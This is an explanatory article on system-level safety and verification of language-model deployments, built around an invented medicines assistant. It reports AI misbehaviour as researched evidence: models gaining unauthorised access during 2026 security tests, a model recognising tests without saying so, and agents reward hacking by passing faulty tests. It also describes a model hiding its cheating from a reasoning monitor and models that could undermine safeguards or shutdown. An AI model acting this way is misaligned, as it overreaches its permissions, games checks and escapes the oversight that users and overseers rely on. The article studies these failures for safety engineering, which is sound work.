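# System-level safety and external verification in the governance of language models

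## What a deployed language-model system is made of

A language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. Most people use one only as part of a product, for which a company or public body has written instructions, connected documents and tools, added filters and checks, and hired staff to deal with problems. System-level safety aims to make this whole system safe, not only the network. It goes together with external verification, in which something other than the model checks the model's outputs, its actions or people's claims about its safety against a stated requirement. Neither idea began with AI. System safety is an engineering discipline that has been applied to software-controlled machinery for decades, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes its lessons as central to how aviation and healthcare organise themselves.

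In ordinary talk, "the AI" can mean the network or everything around it, and many arguments about safety depend on which one the speaker means. Here, "model" means the network by itself, and "system" means the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, checks, operators and users, and the organisation that runs it. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 defines "system" more narrowly in its glossary, as one or more models plus components such as user interfaces and content filters. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that this definition covers only the software. It leaves out users and staff, and therefore remedies such as work protocols, training requirements and bans on some uses. The wider definition is more useful to anyone who has to run such a system, because a staff rota or a work instruction is often easier to change than a network.

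### One question through the medicines assistant

The medicines assistant is an invented example with invented numbers. A public health service runs it on a website where anyone can ask about medicines. It gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 (2%) would be wrong if nothing checked them.

A father types that his four-year-old daughter has a fever and that his paracetamol syrup is labelled "250 mg in 5 ml". He asks how much she can have.

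The software first combines the father's question with the standing instructions, a page of text that the service's staff wrote and the model receives with every question. The father never sees these instructions. They restrict the model to answering questions about medicines, using only the passages supplied with each question, and they require that a person take over whenever someone mentions an overdose.

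In the next step, called retrieval, a search program fetches the passages closest to the question from the approved medicines list, which the service's pharmacists maintain. It returns the entry on paracetamol for children, which gives the dose for a four-year-old as 240 mg (10 ml of the standard syrup) up to four times in 24 hours. The model then uses the instructions, the passage and the question to produce a draft answer of 10 ml up to four times in 24 hours.

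The draft matches the passage, but it is wrong for this family. Standard syrup contains 120 mg in 5 ml. The father has the stronger syrup, and 10 ml of it contains 500 mg, a little over twice as much as 10 ml of the standard syrup.

Before any draft goes out, it passes through a dose check, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it. The program picks out the child's age, the strength on the label and the volume in the draft, multiplies 10 ml by 50 mg per ml, and compares the result with the limit in the approved list. The result, 500 mg, is above the 240 mg limit, so the program blocks the draft and puts the whole exchange in a queue for the pharmacist on duty. Engineers call this step escalation. The pharmacist writes a new reply advising the father not to use the strong syrup and to buy the standard one, and he gets it a few minutes later than he would have got the draft.

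The last part is the log, which records the question, the passages, the versions of the model and the instructions, the draft, the result of the dose check, the pharmacist's reply and the time of each step. Without it, nobody could work out afterwards whether the list, the model or the check caused an error, or count how often the same error happens. Most questions never reach a pharmacist, because the draft passes the dose check and goes out within seconds.

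### Safety, reliability and security

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", the usual definition in engineering standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Somebody therefore has to decide whether 200 wrong drafts a day are tolerable for this use and these users, because no laboratory can measure that. The guide calls for a review of that decision when better technology makes a lower risk affordable.

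The guide also advises against the word "safe" and recommends naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". The public tends to take "safe" as a promise of protection from every hazard, which no product can keep. Following that advice, the health service would do better to say that it blocks doses above the approved limit than to advertise a safe assistant.

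The guide defines "hazard" broadly, as a potential source of harm. The engineer Nancy Leveson, whose work Dobbe applies to AI, defines it more narrowly as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. The narrow definition is more useful to designers because it identifies states they can try to rule out. In the father's case, the hazard is a reply on its way to him that recommends too large a dose. One such dose would probably not injure a healthy child, but four a day for several days could damage her liver. The service cannot control how long the fever lasts or how closely the father reads the label, but it can control whether the reply is sent.

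The ISO/IEC guide ranks ways of reducing risk. Designers should first remove the hazard by design, then add guards, and only then rely on information for the user, because even good guards fail or get bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. In the medicines assistant, taking every dose figure from a fixed table, so that the model never writes one, would count as design. The dose check is a guard. A line under each reply advising people to read the label is information, and under the guide, it cannot replace the other two.

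Reliability is different from safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. In the father's case, the retrieval program and the model both met theirs. The program found the right entry and the model repeated it faithfully in the draft, but the result was still a double dose. A system can also be safe when one of its components is unreliable. Dobbe gives the example of aviation, where weather forecasts are often wrong but flights are safe because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes. A lower error rate doesn't necessarily make a system safer. If the model's developer halved the wrong drafts from 200 a day to 100, but the errors that disappeared were all misspelt brand names, the father's daughter would be no safer. Leveson's larger claim, that safety emerges only from the whole system, builds on cases like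 these.

Security is resistance to an adversary who looks for ways to make the system fail. If an intruder gets into the approved list and changes 240 mg to 2,400 mg, the draft will match the altered list, the dose check will pass it because it uses the same list, and the system will send the reply with the wrong dose. A 2% error rate measured on ordinary questions does not predict how often this will happen, because attackers do not choose their questions at random.

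### Verification, validation and two senses of "external"

Engineers check a product through verification and validation. In the terms of NASA's systems engineering handbook, they verify a product to answer the question "Was the end product realized right?", comparing it with its written requirements, usually in a controlled setting. They validate it to answer the question "Was the right end product realized?", trying it under realistic conditions, with typical users, to find out whether it does what the customer needs.

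To see why both are necessary, suppose the father's message leaves out the strength of the syrup. The dose check assumes the standard strength, as its specification requires, works out 240 mg and lets the draft through. Every test against the specification would succeed, but the child would still get 500 mg. Only someone who watched real parents use the assistant would discover that many of them never mention the label. The remedy is to add a requirement that the assistant ask for the strength before it gives any dose in millilitres. The ISO/IEC guide calls what the father did "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. Under the guide, designers should allow for such misuse.

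Verification in this classical sense need not involve an outsider. NASA notes that the product's developer often carries it out, with the customer and the end user taking part. Writers on AI use the word "external" for two separate things.

One kind of external verification is a check from outside the model. A checker is a component or person with authority to block, correct or escalate the model's output, such as the dose check or the pharmacist. Both work while the system is running, on every answer or on those that reach them. But the health service wrote the dose check and pays the pharmacist, so neither is outside the organisation.

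The other kind of check is an examination by an assessor independent of both the model's developer and the body that deploys it. The assessor looks at the system, or at a claim about it, typically before launch and at intervals afterwards. Such an assessor might find that the dose check cannot read "two teaspoons", but will not be there to step in when a parent types it. A service can have one kind of check and lack the other, so a buyer who is told that a product has been "externally verified" needs to know which kind the supplier means.

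### Safety work inside the model

A developer trains a language model in stages before deploying it. After the first stage, on a very large body of text, the model only continues whatever text it receives, and it can give a fatal dose of a drug as fluently as a correct one. The developer then changes this behavior through further training.

In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second network learns from these marks to predict which answers people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the model so that its answers score higher with that network. Developers can do part of this job with less human labour by using written principles. The model criticises its own draft against a principle and then revises it, and the revisions become training material. Refusal training adds examples of requests that the model should decline. With too little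 of it, the medicines assistant would help someone plan an overdose, and with too much, it would refuse to help the father.

AI companies do not treat this training as sufficient on its own. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes training its Claude models to be helpful, harmless and honest, then managing unexpected behaviour through work on "the models themselves and the safety structures we build around them". Dobbe goes further, arguing that training on human feedback may make a model more reliable but cannot by itself support a claim of safety, because safety requirements come from the setting where people use the system.

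In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, during security tests, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A fault in an outside contractor's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by another Claude model in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had deliberately switched off the usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a deployed model would do such things, but they do show that training had not removed the tendency. Anthropic also planned a review with METR, an independent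 assessor.

Interpretability is the attempt to find out what goes on inside the network. While a model works, its internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't understand just by reading them. For years the leading teams hoped to reverse-engineer the whole mechanism. In December 2025 Neel Nanda explained why the team at Google DeepMind had given up that aim for more practical ones. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a Claude model that showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it could recognise a test. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations for a prompt about being in a test and those for a prompt about talking to a real user, and used it to suppress the recognition so that they could continue testing. This crude method worked where ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing,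 though Nanda still calls interpretability "not a silver bullet".

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer technique for putting activations into words. It starts with two copies of the model under study and trains one to turn an activation into a short text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A more accurate reconstruction means the text carried more information about the activation. Anthropic's auditors used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output never mentioned one. Other methods confirmed the findings. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward texts for correctly describing what the model is doing.

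Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, reports a move away from seeking full explanations and towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, the easier way to monitor it, may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly. A day earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) reported similar concerns across the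 field, saying that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers understand their limits poorly, and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

A health service that pays for access to a commercial model normally can't do any of this work itself, because it has no access to the model's activations and little or no say in its training. But it can choose a different model, rewrite the standing instructions, correct the medicines list, tighten the dose check and add a pharmacist to the evening shift.

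## Deciding what has to be safe: the model or the whole system

Before launching its medicines assistant, the health service has to decide what it will call safe. It could accept the developer's test results for the model and treat everything else as ordinary software. Or it could make no claim of safety until it has examined the whole assistant, including the pharmacists on duty and the parents who type the questions. Most organisations that deploy language models are in a similar position. According to *Enmo Safety* (2026), they cannot retrain the model, so they pick one from a catalogue, add instructions and connecting code, and rely on the provider's training and their own additions for safety.

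Even specialists can leave it unclear whether they mean the model or the whole system. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its AI was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" in that argument meant the network alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The ambiguity matters because an argument that holds for the network alone might fail once the network has tools.

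In this dispute, people often confuse the decision about what to examine before calling anything safe with the decision about where to make changes. The case for looking at the whole system is very strong for the first decision and much weaker for the second.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* distinguishes accidents caused by the failure of a component from those caused by interactions between components that have not failed. In simpler electromechanical machinery, most accidents came from broken parts, so making the parts more reliable made the machine safer. Software removed many of the physical limits on complexity, and designers began to connect parts in more ways than anyone could predict.

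One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Magnetic sensors in its legs were meant to detect contact with the ground so that the software could shut off the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors also gave a brief false signal whenever the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. This happened even though the sensors behaved as engineers expected and the software met its requirements.

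Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property: it exists only at the level of the whole system, just as an apple's shape is a property of the apple and not of its cells. An inspector can test whether a valve is reliable, but its safety depends on the plant around it. The same is true of software. Leveson therefore calls it misguided to assign safety levels to software apart from a particular use, as some international standards did when she wrote.

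Dobbe applies this to AI with the example of a model that predicts where crimes will happen. Its developers can reduce the measured bias in its predictions, but if officers already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will keep making more arrests there, and those arrests become data for retraining the model. He also discusses a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. Investigators found that Tesla had not designed the car's control system to recognise a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Better vision would have helped, but so would limiting the feature to roads where such a mistake could not kill anyone. In his reply to the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because people can state safety requirements only for a particular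 use.

This argument shows that testing one part, however thoroughly, cannot establish that the whole system is safe. The remedy may still lie within that part. In Leveson's theory, engineers keep a system safe by constraining how its components behave, and one more line in the software requirements might have been enough to save the Mars lander. Unlike a valve, a language model can ask the father what strength his syrup is. So much of the assistant's behaviour comes from the model that evidence about it is more useful than evidence about a valve would be. Although no developer can show that a model is safe for every use, a developer can show that one model gives made-up doses less often than another. A health service choosing between them would want to know that, even if Dobbe would call it a matter of reliability rather than safety.

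### What the model is not told

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link or open an attachment, and its text can be identical to that of an ordinary office email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which an attacker has no reason to show the model. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to train it never to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather defend against phishing where the email arrives, with scanners and lists of blocked addresses, which work equally well when a person wrote the email.

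They see the same pattern in biology. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general laboratory knowledge, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

The medicines assistant faces a similar problem when someone asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. A mother who has just found her toddler with an open packet may use the same words as a person thinking of suicide. Refusing would leave the mother without help, while simply answering might endanger the other person. Under the service's standing instructions, a human takes over at this point, so the model never has to guess who is asking.

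Narayanan and Kapoor's claim mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to many other failures, such as bias and adversarial inputs. They exclude overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. Much of what could go wrong with the medicines assistant is overreliance of this kind, so their essay gives the health service no reason to ignore its model's error rate. They also make exceptions within misuse for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

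How widely the argument applies depends on what the model can read. An attacker can always withhold the incriminating part, even from a more capable model. An honest operator can supply more context, such as the caller's earlier questions. When the essay appeared, most people used models through a chat window. Many now use agents, which are models that plan and use tools with little human direction. An agent may read a whole mailbox before it writes an email, which gives it far more context than the model in the phishing example had, but someone still controls what it can read.

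### Singhal's distinction between safety and security

AI companies set out many of their safety commitments in frontier safety frameworks. A framework names capabilities that the company considers dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards it will apply once a model has them. California now requires large developers to publish one. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that these frameworks provide security, which companies and lawmakers mislabel as safety. Singhal uses "security" in a sense common in computing, to mean enforcing a policy that divides a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. This sense is broader than resistance to an adversary.

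Singhal compares safety and security on three points:

- **Reference.** People measure safety against the risk that society will tolerate, which is the ISO/IEC definition. They measure security against a policy that its owner wrote.
- **Scope.** Safety covers the whole system, with its users and their foreseeable misuse. Security guards a boundary, often around a single component.
- **End state.** Safety work can stop, at least until conditions change, when the remaining risk is tolerable. Security work against an adversary who adapts never reaches such a point.

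Singhal classes the frameworks as security on each point. The developer writes the thresholds, guards the model and its perimeter, and decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient. Meta promises in its framework to keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal compares this to locking a gun in a safe. The gun is secure, but whether people get shot depends on laws, liability, training and norms. The "conscience fallacy" in the paper's title is the belief that a system is safe because its makers have installed a conscience in its most visible component.

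The point about reference matters most because it concerns who decides that a risk is tolerable. It also applies to the health service. The dose check enforces limits that the service's own pharmacists maintain, so by this measure it too is only security until someone accountable to the public agrees that the limits and the remaining errors are tolerable. The contrast in end states is less convincing. New drugs and new kinds of users keep arriving, so a medicines service never finishes its safety work either. Singhal presents all three as analytical contrasts, not fixed borders, accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary, and leaves open how well the frameworks work. The paper is therefore an argument about what companies may claim and gives no evidence that their safeguards fail.

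### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much can go wrong when a person uses a knowledgeable model. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave one or two scenarios to each of 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

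The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which did not have the models, chose the right action about as often as the people using them and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

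Communication broke down in both directions, as the transcripts show.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentions a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before a relevant condition came up in the conversation. One reason was that people left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also responded inconsistently to small differences in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the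 other to seek emergency care.

At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The usual tests before launch would have missed all this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7%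 of cases, far more often than real people, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models are far behind those on sale now. A lack of medical knowledge cannot explain most of the gap, because a model with perfect knowledge would have gained only about five points on the direct test. But a newer model might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation instead of several, which would be an improvement in the model itself. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out symptoms they did not have, and they used a plain chat window without the checks a health service would add. The trial is strong evidence that tests of a model alone are a poor guide to what happens when people use it, but it does not show how much better a carefully built system would have done.

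This suggests that the father who leaves out the strength of his syrup is a typical user of the health service. If the 2% error rate came from tests with complete, well-written questions, it is a poor guide to the error rate on questions like his.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a comparable gap without human users. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong value, so every correct solution failed. Vaid told the agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Any agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

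When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

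Catching cheats prevented less further cheating than one would expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the record was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in those networks followed the rule on their second problem.

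These experiments also contain some of the best evidence for working on the model itself. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although the same surroundings led nearly every agent running on another model to cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because a different study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The evidence is also limited because 14 of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

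Still, the health service should note that the trouble started when a check accepted something it should have rejected. Suppose the medicines assistant stored every reply that passed the dose check and used it as an example for later replies. A single wrong dose that passed the check could then appear in many other answers, even though a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states that a system made up entirely of safe agents can still behave unsafely. It also argues from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot work out, that once a model has external memory and tools, nobody can certify or enforce its safety after the fact. External verification is still possible for some limited claims, because results of this kind rule out only a single procedure that gives the right verdict on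 every possible program. An engineer may still be able to prove one limited claim about one program, for example that the dose check never passes more than 240 mg for a four-year-old.

### Replies in defence of work on the model

Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). The paper argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that aligning models is not useless. O'Keefe adds the question of where a given measure does the most good, and the answer can differ by hazard.

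Content that is harmful in any context is the easiest case for the model. Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave intimate images made without the subject's consent as an example, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone consented. It can only refuse all intimate images. They still consider that refusal worthwhile, because it blocks far fewer harmless uses than refusing to write any emails would. This suggests that a workable rule is to train the model to refuse wherever refusing blocks few harmless uses. Patients would lose almost nothing if the medicines assistant never explained how to extract a controlled drug from a prescription medicine.

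When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can run the model on their own computer without a surrounding system of filters, logs or human review. The only safeguards that remain are those inside the network, and Brundage notes in *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)* that people who have the weights can undo them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that developers of closed models have the advantage of being able to watch for misuse and trace it afterwards. This is easier than refusing misuse at the time, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account.

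For open models, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend asking how much risk a release adds to what already exists. In early 2024 they judged the added risk low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities. That now looks like an underestimate, because later that year a Google system built on a language model found a previously unknown vulnerability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. When a developer releases weights, nobody can say what system the model will end up in, so the case for safety has to depend much more on evidence about the model than it does for the medicines assistant.

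A harder objection is that sufficiently capable agents could get around outside checks. The frameworks that Singhal criticises already anticipate models that undermine their safeguards or interfere with shutdown, and in Anthropic's incidents of July 2026, models gained unauthorised access. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model using a monitor that read its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Brundage compares the general difficulty to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars behaved differently during emissions tests. For models that can evade outside checks, those checks need support from training and from methods that read the model's internal activity. The objection has little force for the medicines assistant, because its model only drafts text for other components to check.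 It would carry more weight if the service let the model issue prescriptions.

Singhal warns against putting so much judgement into a single component, because a systematic flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Engineers call this common-mode failure, meaning that one shared cause defeats several safeguards together. But a flaw shared by many deployments is also a good reason to repair the model itself. If 50 health services use a model that confuses two similar drug names, one correction by the developer helps all 50, while 50 separate checks would cost more and some services would never build one.

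A bad update spreads just as quickly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that a system's owner may have no control over an outside company's changes to the model, so the owner may no longer be running the version it tested. The health service should ask its supplier for a fixed version and repeat its own tests before moving to a new one.

### Capability gained outside the model

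Much of AI governance relies on developers testing a model before release to find out what it can do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that such testing is becoming less reliable because a growing share of progress comes from improvements that leave the underlying model unchanged. The paper describes three kinds of these improvements.

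Inference gain, systems gain and asset gain can each make a model more dangerous after it has passed its tests. Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works on an answer. With a technique for combining many attempts, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting. Systems gain comes from tools and from scaffolds, the code that organises a model's work. Google's vulnerability finder, Big Sleep, combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Asset gain comes from things that the developer's testers never had, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

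Goemans and colleagues therefore want governance to cover more than the model. Companies whose products make a model significantly more capable would test those products themselves. Regulators would examine how AI companies are run as well as what they release. Agents would carry identifiers, there would be limits on what people may delegate to them, and cloud providers might watch for signs of misuse. Some harm would still occur, so society would also need to become more resilient, for instance through screening by the companies that make DNA to order. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law restricts monitoring in the cloud, that rules for organisations can become box-ticking, and that it is difficult to pick out the few important products among a very large number.

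One objection is that the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the model remains the main constraint. Goemans and colleagues reply that cheap improvements increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the best model still sets the upper limit. Both points can be true. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on some of the responsibility. However, the paper does not propose relieving developers of theirs, and says that governance of models "should be complemented rather than replaced". The European Union already places separate duties on models and on systems.

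Brundage thinks that even the system is too narrow a focus, and that assessors should examine the whole company, including its individual systems. A product can keep its name while the company changes the model, instructions and computing power behind it, so assessors may struggle to say which system they assessed. The company itself changes more slowly. Assessors can interview its staff and read its internal documents to find out whether it follows its own policies, including for systems it uses only in-house.

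### Insufficient or unnecessary?

The argument shows that work inside the model is not enough on its own, but such work may still be necessary, as Narayanan and Kapoor, Singhal, and Goemans and colleagues all say.

The number of wrong answers that reach users is the number of answers, multiplied by the share that the model gets wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors that the checks miss. If the medicines assistant drafts 10,000 answers a day, the model gets 2% wrong, and the checks catch 90% of those, then 20 wrong answers reach users each day (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10). That number falls to 10 if the developer halves the model's error rate or if the service improves its checks to catch 95% of errors, and to 5 if both happen. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a better model's remaining errors may be the hardest to catch.

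In this calculation, a better model is worth as much as a better check, so the service should pay for whichever is cheaper. But the calculation includes only answers that somebody has counted as wrong. If a father doesn't mention that his syrup is strong and the service sends him a double dose, that answer is not among the 200, and neither a better model nor a stricter check against the same specification would add it to the count. The service will find such cases only by studying how the whole system, including the father, could cause harm.

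## Finding the ways the system can cause harm

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding cases like the father's before they injure anyone. It builds on Leveson's theory that safety depends on controlling how the parts of a system interact, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the procedure step by step.

Older methods concentrate on breakdowns. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work out how each part of a system could fail. In fault tree analysis, they trace an accident back through the failures that could have produced it. Both would help the health service prepare for a crash of its retrieval program, but they are less useful for the double dose of syrup, where nothing failed. With STPA, the analyst starts from outcomes that people refuse to accept, then looks for decisions anywhere in the system, by software or by staff,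 that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they helped develop the method, and the evidence cited in their handbook is mostly workshop presentations.

### Losses and hazards

The people with a stake in the system first agree which losses they will not accept. For the medicines assistant, the health service and patients' representatives might name three: a medicine injures or kills someone, someone's illness gets worse because help came too late, and private health information reaches outsiders. They don't name components at this stage, because an analyst who wrote "the model gives a wrong dose" would already be overlooking other possible causes of harm, such as the pharmacists' rota.

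Next come the hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten. It also advises against using the word "unsafe" in them, because the point of the list is to spell out what "unsafe" means. Three are enough for this example:

- Excessive dose: the assistant gives a dose above the limit for the person who will take it.
- Unattended emergency: a user has reported an emergency and no person is dealing with it.
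- Exposed record: one user can read another user's messages.

Reversing a hazard turns it into a rule for the whole system, such as "the assistant must not give a dose above the limit for the person who will take it". The rule has to cover "the person who will take it" because a rule about "the user" would leave out children whose parents type the question.

### Who controls what

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what has authority over each part of the system. Every controller, whether a person or a program, takes control actions and gets feedback about their effects. It also has a process model, meaning its picture of the thing it controls. A pharmacist's process model is what she believes about the patient. The dose check's is a few stored values, such as the patient's age. A simplified structure for the medicines assistant looks like this:

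| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the service | Sets the pharmacists' rota, switches the assistant on or off | Monthly figures |
| Model | Drafts replies, hands conversations over to a pharmacist | The user's messages and the retrieved passages |
| Dose check | Releases or blocks a draft | Age, strength and volume, if the text gives them |
| Pharmacist on duty | Takes over a conversation, writes replies, hands it back | The exchange so far |
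| User | Gives or takes the medicine | The reply, the label and the patient's condition |

Drawing the structure can expose a flaw by itself. Here, the service gets no feedback from the user after it replies, so nobody learns how much the child swallowed. Dobbe describes a far worse case of missing feedback, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk-classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe argues that the authorities' picture of the process should have included how a false accusation affects a family's finances and health.

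### Four ways for an action to be unsafe

For each control action, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller does not give it; gives it when it is harmful; gives it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or applies it too long. For each entry in the resulting list, the analyst records the controller, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the hazard.

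Suppose a mother writes that her toddler "has been at the paracetamol and half the strip is gone". The model should hand her over to a pharmacist, but it replies with advice on storing medicines, so the required action is not given. One possible cause is that the standing instructions require a person to take over when someone mentions an overdose, and the mother described one without using the word.

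An action can also be harmful when every component meets its specification. Another mother asks how much paracetamol to give for a fever and doesn't say who has it. The retrieval program returns the adult entry, 1,000 mg up to four times in 24 hours, and the model repeats it correctly. The dose check finds no age in the message, applies the adult limit as its specification requires, and releases the draft. The mother crushes two 500 mg tablets into jam for her seven-year-old son, which gives him four times his 250 mg limit in the approved list.

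The entry for this case should read "the dose check releases an adult dose when the patient is a child". It should not read "when the program has recorded the patient as an adult", because that is a cause, which the analyst looks for separately. Here, the program's stored value was wrong because the conversation had no step to correct it.

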